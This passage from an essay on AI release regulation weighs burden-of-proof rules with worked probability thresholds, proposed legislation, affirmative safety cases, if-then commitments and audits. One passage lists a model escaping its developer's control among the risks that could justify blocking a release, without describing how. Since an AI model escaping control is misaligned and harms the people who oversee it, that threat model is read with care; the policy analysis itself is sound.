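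| 10% | 0.09 | 478 | 48,156 |
| 2% | 0.49 | 142 | 14,266 |

If the probability is already below about 1%, the formula gives a Λ above 1, so the developer could release the model without this test. Only evidence of danger would then justify withholding the model.

Active Site's laboratory trial had a likelihood ratio of 0.07 against the possibility that AI quadruples novices' odds of success. If L is 100, that is strong enough evidence to justify a release for someone who gave this possibility a 10% chance beforehand, but not for someone who gave it 50%. The ratio against a doubling was 0.42, which is enough only for someone who had put the chance of a doubling at about 2% or lower. Two people can read the trial correctly and still disagree about whether it justifies a release, because they started with different prior probabilities or different values of L.

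### What does the burden of proof add?

If everyone agreed on p and L, nobody would need a burden of proof, because they could compare p with the threshold. In practice, officials may know only that the chance of danger is between 0.3% and 4%. If the threshold is 1%, they can't tell whether the model is above or below it. The model is then released if the government has the burden of proof and withheld if the developer has it.

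People often argue that whoever creates a risk should have to show it is acceptable. AI developers earn money from a release, while strangers may suffer the harm. This is a good reason to make developers pay for tests, but a weaker reason to block every uncertain release, because strangers also benefit. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law, under which liability depends on whether a developer took reasonable care, over stricter forms of liability. One reason is that negligence law takes more account of these shared benefits.

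Developers also know more about their models than anyone else, and Ramakrishnan points out that society relies heavily on them to discover the risks. But a court can help a party that lacks information in two ways. Suppose a company has patented a manufacturing process and suspects that a competitor is secretly using it. The court can presume that the competitor is using the patented process unless it proves otherwise, or order the competitor to reveal its process. Only the presumption changes who loses if the evidence remains unclear. Developers' knowledge is therefore a strong reason to give them the burden of production, but it doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof.

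Ramakrishnan proposes a rule for lawsuits that lies between the two. If a model did something closely resembling an intentional crime, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

It also makes sense to give the job of testing to whoever can do it most cheaply. That is usually the developer, which has the computers, the staff and a version of the model without safeguards. But governments may know more about particular attackers or weapons, and a developer's own test is less credible than one that somebody else has checked.

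Finally, some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Nobody can recall published weights, so L is higher for them than for an online service, and the threshold for withholding them is lower. A government that raises L because weights can't be recalled, and also shifts the burden of proof to the developer for that reason, may be counting the same fact twice.

### One model under four rules

Suppose a developer has built a model that might be able to shut down hospital networks. The tests are inconclusive, and everyone puts the chance that it is dangerous at 4%. The developer wants to publish the weights and sell access through an online service. L is 100 for the weights and 10 for the service, so the thresholds are about 1% and 9%. On these numbers, the developer should withhold the weights, because 4% is above their threshold, but may open the service, because 4% is below its threshold.

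Under a rule of **proof of danger**, the government has to show that the model is more likely than not dangerous. It can't, so both releases go ahead. Publishing the weights has an expected loss of 4 units, compared with 0.96 for withholding them. The government doesn't always have to wait for victims under this rule, because evidence of danger can also come from modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends using alongside observed harm. But the rule gives the developer no reason to run such tests itself.

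Under a rule of **proof of safety**, the developer has to show that the chance of danger is below 1%. It can't do this either, so neither release goes ahead. Withholding is right for the weights but wrong for the service, where it means a loss of 0.96 units and release would mean a loss of only 0.4.

With a **divided burden**, the developer must test the model and hand over the results, but the government must persuade a judge that the model is more likely than not dangerous. Both releases go ahead because the evidence is inconclusive, as they do under proof of danger. The advantage is that officials get test results. Without the duty to test, they might not have known whether the chance of danger was 4% or 60%.

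Anthropic has proposed a law of this kind. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), its draft would require the largest developers to test their models and publish reports. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

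According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge to stop a release, and no other agency could stop one. This would give developers much more protection than they had when the department restricted Claude Fable 5 with a letter. As a developer, Anthropic has an interest in the proposal, but having to go before a judge would also make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike.

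The published descriptions of the draft specify how large the harm must be but not how probable. A judge could reasonably decide that a 4% chance of a deadly attack is a "foreseeable" risk, or that it isn't. The requirement that the risk be near-term could also exclude dangers that build up gradually over many releases.

The remaining option, a **sliding standard**, requires stronger evidence for a more costly measure and weaker evidence for restricting an irreversible release. In this example, the developer has to withhold the weights but may open the service. Suppose officials also consider a lighter measure, such as a month of staged access, that costs a tenth as much as withholding the service and prevents half of the harm. L is then 10 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 50 and the threshold is about 2%, so a 4% chance is enough to justify staged access.

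| Rule | Are the weights published? | Does the service open? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of danger | Yes | Yes | Developers gain by not looking for danger |
| Proof of safety | No | No | Useful models stay back when tests are unclear |
| Divided burden | Yes | Yes | Better evidence may still fall short of the standard |
| Sliding standard | No | Yes, after staged access | Somebody has to choose L |

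The sliding standard gives the best results here because it uses the same calculation that defined the right answer. In practice, officials could choose a value of L that produced the decision they wanted, and developers would struggle to predict what they had to prove. A government could limit these problems by publishing a few fixed tiers in advance.

### The case for making developers prove safety

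Wasil and colleagues (2024) give the best-developed version of proof of safety in *Affirmative safety*. They argue that developers should have to present evidence that they are keeping risks below limits set by a regulator, and that a lack of clear evidence of danger isn't enough. They point out that other dangerous industries already work this way. The designer of a nuclear reactor, for example, must show that damage to its core is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

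For AI, they suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the risk that AI-enabled biological weapons create a major threat to global security, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society hasn't prepared for. They stress that these numbers are only illustrations. A developer could support its case with evidence about the model's behavior, internal workings and training, and about the company's security and emergency plans.

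This approach rewards developers for finding better ways to show that a model is safe. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also expect it to encourage phased releases and competition between developers to make the most convincing safety case. They want regulators rather than companies to set the limits, because companies may tolerate more risk than the public would. They also want a margin of safety, so that developers have to act well before a model's risk becomes intolerable.

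However, Raman and colleagues don't think every detectable increase in risk should count as intolerable, and they would treat a small effect as a reason for further testing. A careful study might find, for example, that a model makes people's answers only 10% more accurate. If any detected effect could block a release, developers would have a reason to run less sensitive tests.

Engineers can estimate how often a whole reactor will fail by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. Nobody can yet do the same for a language model, which weakens the comparison with nuclear power. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Their risk limits also don't specify a time period. If twenty developers each created a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the total risk over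 ten years would be about 1 in 500.

### Does proof of safety amount to a ban?

Some supporters of placing the burden of proof on developers have asked them to prove beyond reasonable doubt that their models are safe. Critics reply that nobody knows what such a proof would look like, so the rule would in effect ban AI development. They add that if regulators enforced it less literally, developers might submit thousands of pages of paperwork that only a large company could afford, or prove something narrow that has little to do with the real danger.

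The objection that developers can't prove a negative is strong against any rule that requires them to exclude every possible harm. It doesn't apply in the same way to a bounded standard, which requires only that the risk be below a stated limit, because showing that a probability is below 1% doesn't require proving a negative.

A bounded standard can still be too strict for anyone to meet. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous before testing, and a regulator requires that chance to be below 1 in 100,000. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers 0.01% of the time, a developer would need about 230,000 clean answers, more than twice the largest test Kaur considers feasible.

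Wasil and colleagues' limit is easier to meet than this because it applies to the harm, not to the model's abilities. If safeguards and the other obstacles attackers face meant that a dangerous model would lead to a catastrophe in only 1 in 1,000 cases, a 1% chance that the model is dangerous would meet the limit. The developer would then need good evidence for the 1-in-1,000 figure, which may be just as hard to obtain.

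Before adopting a standard, a regulator could test it against a model that nearly everyone considers acceptable. If the model's developer could not have met the standard, the critics are right about it, whatever its supporters intend.

### The cost of delaying safe models

Even a standard that developers can meet will hold back some acceptable models. Suppose that 2 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a safety review passes 80% of the acceptable models and 5% of the dangerous ones. The review then blocks about 20 acceptable models and 1.9 dangerous ones. Let blocking an acceptable model do 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one do L units. If L is 100, the review prevents 190 units of harm and causes about 20, so it is well worthwhile. If L is 5, it prevents only 9.5 units and does more harm than good.

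The review breaks even when L is about 10. A strict review is therefore easier to defend for published weights than for an online service, and for help with biological weapons than for help with ordinary fraud. Supporters of requiring proof of safety can also answer that most delays are temporary, because a developer that fails can run better tests and return. A needless delay therefore usually does less harm than needlessly withholding the model forever.

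### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

All these calculations need a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from asteroids. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no comparable theory of it, so the estimates are people's guesses.

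The guesses vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. A government with a threshold of 1% would therefore reach a different decision depending on which group it asked. But these forecasts cover all AI over many decades, so officials couldn't use either figure as the probability that one new model is dangerous.

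Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why a forecaster's record doesn't help much. If one forecaster always gave the true probability and another did the same except for rounding anything below 1% up to 1%, a common scoring method would need around 100 million forecasts to show with reasonable confidence which was better. People who exaggerate very small risks can therefore look like excellent forecasters.

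As L grows, the threshold 1/(1 + L) falls towards zero, so anyone who treats extinction as an infinite loss would have to withhold every model that had any chance of causing it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The usual response, as with the strictest versions of the precautionary principle, is that withholding a model can also contribute to a catastrophe.

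They conclude that those who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates, which is close to the rule of proof of danger. Their argument rests partly on political legitimacy, since they believe governments shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious reason to be wary of bans that rest on guesswork. But the people a dangerous release might harm haven't agreed to the developer's estimate either.

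One reader commented below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. Even a government that refuses to give a number acts as if it had one. If it values L at 100 and allows a release, it is acting as if the chance of danger were below 1%.

The objection is also weaker for many release decisions than for extinction risk. Testers can see whether a model breaks into a realistic network, and officials often need to know only which side of a threshold the risk is on. If the threshold is 1%, they can decide when their estimates range from 3% to 30%, but not when they range from 0.01% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter added that these policies should also work if the risk is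 high, which a reporting duty alone may not do.

### Temporary restrictions and promises made in advance

If the evidence is inconclusive, a government can adopt a provisional measure, like those allowed by Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's food safety agreement. To stop the measure from lasting indefinitely, the government can set an expiry date and a test for extending it. For example, an order might delay publication of a model's weights for six weeks while independent testers run thirty simulated attacks on a hospital network, and state in advance how many successful attacks would extend the delay.

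Developers can make similar promises before they build a model. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a particular step, such as adding safeguards or pausing, if a model reaches a particular capability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) traces the first company policy of this kind to Anthropic in September 2023 and counts twelve companies with such policies by December 2025. Anthropic added the precautionary safeguards on Claude Opus 4 under such a policy.

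With an advance promise, people can agree on the condition before they know which company it will inconvenience. But the condition has to be specific. Stelling and colleagues found one company that promised to delay deployment "until risks are mitigated" without stating what level of protection would be enough, so an outsider could never show that the company had broken its promise.

Even a specific promise may fail when it becomes expensive to keep. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that the high cost of pausing gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially. He therefore wants each developer to have internal auditors who check whether the company is keeping its commitments.

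In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent auditors with access to confidential information, and describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company rather than a single system. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. An audit today can therefore make a developer's evidence more credible, but not fully trustworthy.

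They also want each audit finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. If auditors had approved a model because of a certain filter, for instance, their approval would end when the developer replaced that filter. Evidence of safety would then expire, as restrictions would, so an old clean result couldn't justify a release indefinitely.

### When is it worth waiting for a test?

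A delay for testing is worthwhile if the result is likely enough to change the decision. For the model with a 4% chance of being dangerous and an L of 100 for its weights, the best choice without further evidence is to withhold the weights, at an expected loss of 0.96 units.

Now suppose a six-week test would flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

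(0.04 × 0.1) / (0.04 × 0.1 + 0.96 × 0.9) ≈ 0.46%,

which is below the 1% threshold, so the developer can publish the weights. If the model fails, the chance rises to about 27% and the weights stay private. The test can still lead to either mistake. The expected cost of publishing a dangerous model that passed is 0.04 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.4 units, and that of withholding an acceptable model that failed is 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.096. The total is about 0.50 units, compared with 0.96 without the test. It is therefore worth running if the test and the delay together cost less than 0.46 units.

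A slightly worse test would not help with this decision. If it flagged only 70% of dangerous models, a model that passed would still have a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. That is above the threshold, so the weights would have to stay private whatever the result. A government would therefore not improve the decision by ordering a delay for such a test.

The burden of proof matters again if nobody has finished the test by the expiry date. If the restriction lapses automatically, the developer gains by obstructing the testers. If it continues automatically, officials who dislike the release have no reason to hurry. The order could instead let the restriction lapse if the officials caused the delay and extend it for a fixed period if the developer did. A judge could decide any dispute over who was responsible.
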